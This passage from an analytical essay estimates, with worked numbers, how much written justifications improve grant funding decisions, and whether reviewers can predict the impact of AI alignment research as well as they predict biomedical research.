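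Suppose 100 researchers each ask for a year's salary, the funder can support ten, and the standard deviation of project value equals the value of an average year of research. If scores correlate with project value at 0.2, choosing by score rather than at random adds about 0.35 years' worth of research per funded project, or 3.5 years in total. If each applicant spends two days on a justification and reviewers spend a total of half a day on each, the process takes 250 working days, or a little over one year, so it is well worth the time.

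But the funder would have known something without the justifications. If CVs alone give a correlation of 0.15 and the written case raises it to 0.20, the writing adds only 10 × 0.05 × 1.75, or about 0.9 years, slightly less than the time spent on it. A 300-word version that takes two hours to write and half an hour to review would use about 31 working days, a seventh of a year. It would be worth that time even if it provided only a fifth of the extra information. So the case for a short justification is much better than for a long one, unless the long one also improves the project.

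Weak forecasts can be more useful when project values vary widely relative to their average. In Li and Agha's data, the standard deviation of citations was about twice the mean. If the same were true of all applicants, and scores had a correlation of 0.2 with citations, funding the top-scoring 10% would yield about 70% more citations per project than choosing at random.

But a single correlation is a poor measure of a panel's usefulness when a few projects matter far more than the rest. Suppose that one of 100 projects is worth 901 units and the others are worth 1 each. A lottery for ten grants has a 10% chance of including the great project, so its ten grants are worth a total of 100 units on average. Suppose also that a panel tends to score great projects a quarter of a standard deviation better than ordinary ones. That corresponds to an AUC of 0.57, about what Li and Agha's results imply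 for papers in the top 0.1% by citations. The panel would fund the great project about 15% of the time, so its ten grants would be worth about 146 units on average, almost half again as much as the lottery's. Yet the correlation between its scores and project value would be only 0.025.

If the panel instead scored great projects a quarter of a standard deviation *worse*, perhaps because they looked strange, it would fund the great one only about 6% of the time. Its grants would average about 67 units, a third less than the lottery's. So for a funder seeking breakthroughs, the value of written justifications depends mostly on how reviewers judge the few exceptional proposals, which is the question with the least evidence.

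The funder would also struggle to tell which kind of panel it had, because even the better panel would miss the great project in about 85 rounds out of 100.

### Is impact harder to predict in alignment research?

All of these calculations borrow correlations from other fields, mostly biomedicine. Alignment research differs in several ways that could make prediction harder or easier.

| Difference | Likely effect on prediction | Confidence |
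|---|---|---|
| No agreed measure of success | Harder, and harder to check | High |
| Disputed foundations | Harder, because reviewers value the same result differently | Fairly high |
| Methods must work on future AI systems | Harder | Moderate |
| Few reviewers, many of whom know one another | Probably harder, but personal knowledge may help | Low |
| Shorter projects | Easier for early results, less so for eventual impact | Moderate |
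| Wider range of proposal quality | Easier to reject weak proposals | Low |

The evidence suggests that reviewers may predict fairly well whether an alignment project will produce its proposed results, but less well whether those results will make AI safer.

The disagreement about success extends to whether some safety work does good or harm. In his exchange with Shah, Ngo wrote that he was confused about this for several kinds of work, including evaluations of AI models and almost all work on governance. Shah argued that such work substantially reduces risk on average. Two reviewers with these views could agree completely about what a project would produce and still give it opposite scores. Biomedical reviewers also disagree about a project's importance, but they seldom disagree about whether curing a disease would be good.

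The lack of an agreed outcome also makes forecasts look less accurate than they are. Suppose the correlation between scores and impact would be 0.3 if both were measured without error. If the scores have a reliability of 0.5 and later ratings of impact only 0.3, the attenuation formula gives an observed correlation of about 0.12. Citations might be more reliable than ratings, but they measure popularity among researchers rather than safety.

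Alignment researchers also have to make predictions about AI systems that do not exist yet. For example, one technique draws out a model's secrets by starting its answer for it. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* expected this to work less well as models become more capable and learn to detect it. A reviewer could therefore be right that a method will work on today's models but wrong about its eventual use. Medical research has a similar problem, since treatments that work in mice often fail in people, but human biology does not change between the proposal and the result.

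The small size of the field limits the choice of reviewers. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time staff work on pragmatic interpretability, the approach that Nanda's team adopted. Once a funder excludes the applicant's colleagues and collaborators, few specialists may remain, and they may share blind spots that averaging their scores can't remove. A reviewer who has worked with an applicant may know things about their judgment that a CV doesn't show. Using that knowledge could improve the funding decision, but the improvement would be evidence for the value of personal knowledge rather than of the written case, and newcomers would be at a disadvantage.

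Shorter projects should be easier for reviewers to predict, and quick results let reviewers learn from their mistakes. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, participants carried out each AI research idea in about 100 hours, whereas an NIH project can run for five years. Nanda and colleagues aim to learn within about two weeks whether a new direction is working. But a quick experiment usually tests only the first steps in a theory of impact. It can show that a test for deception works in the laboratory long before anyone knows whether developers will use it. Some theoretical alignment work may also take years, and wouldn't have this advantage.

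A wider range of proposal quality would make differences easier to see. LTFF's figures imply that it rejected about a quarter of its applications without a full evaluation, which suggests that many were weak or unsuitable, but there is no direct comparison with NIH. If the range of scores were one and a half times as wide and nothing else changed, the range-restriction formula would raise a correlation of 0.2 to about 0.29. Most of the improvement would come from telling poor proposals from good ones, so a funder that already rejects the poor ones would find the good ones as hard to rank as before.
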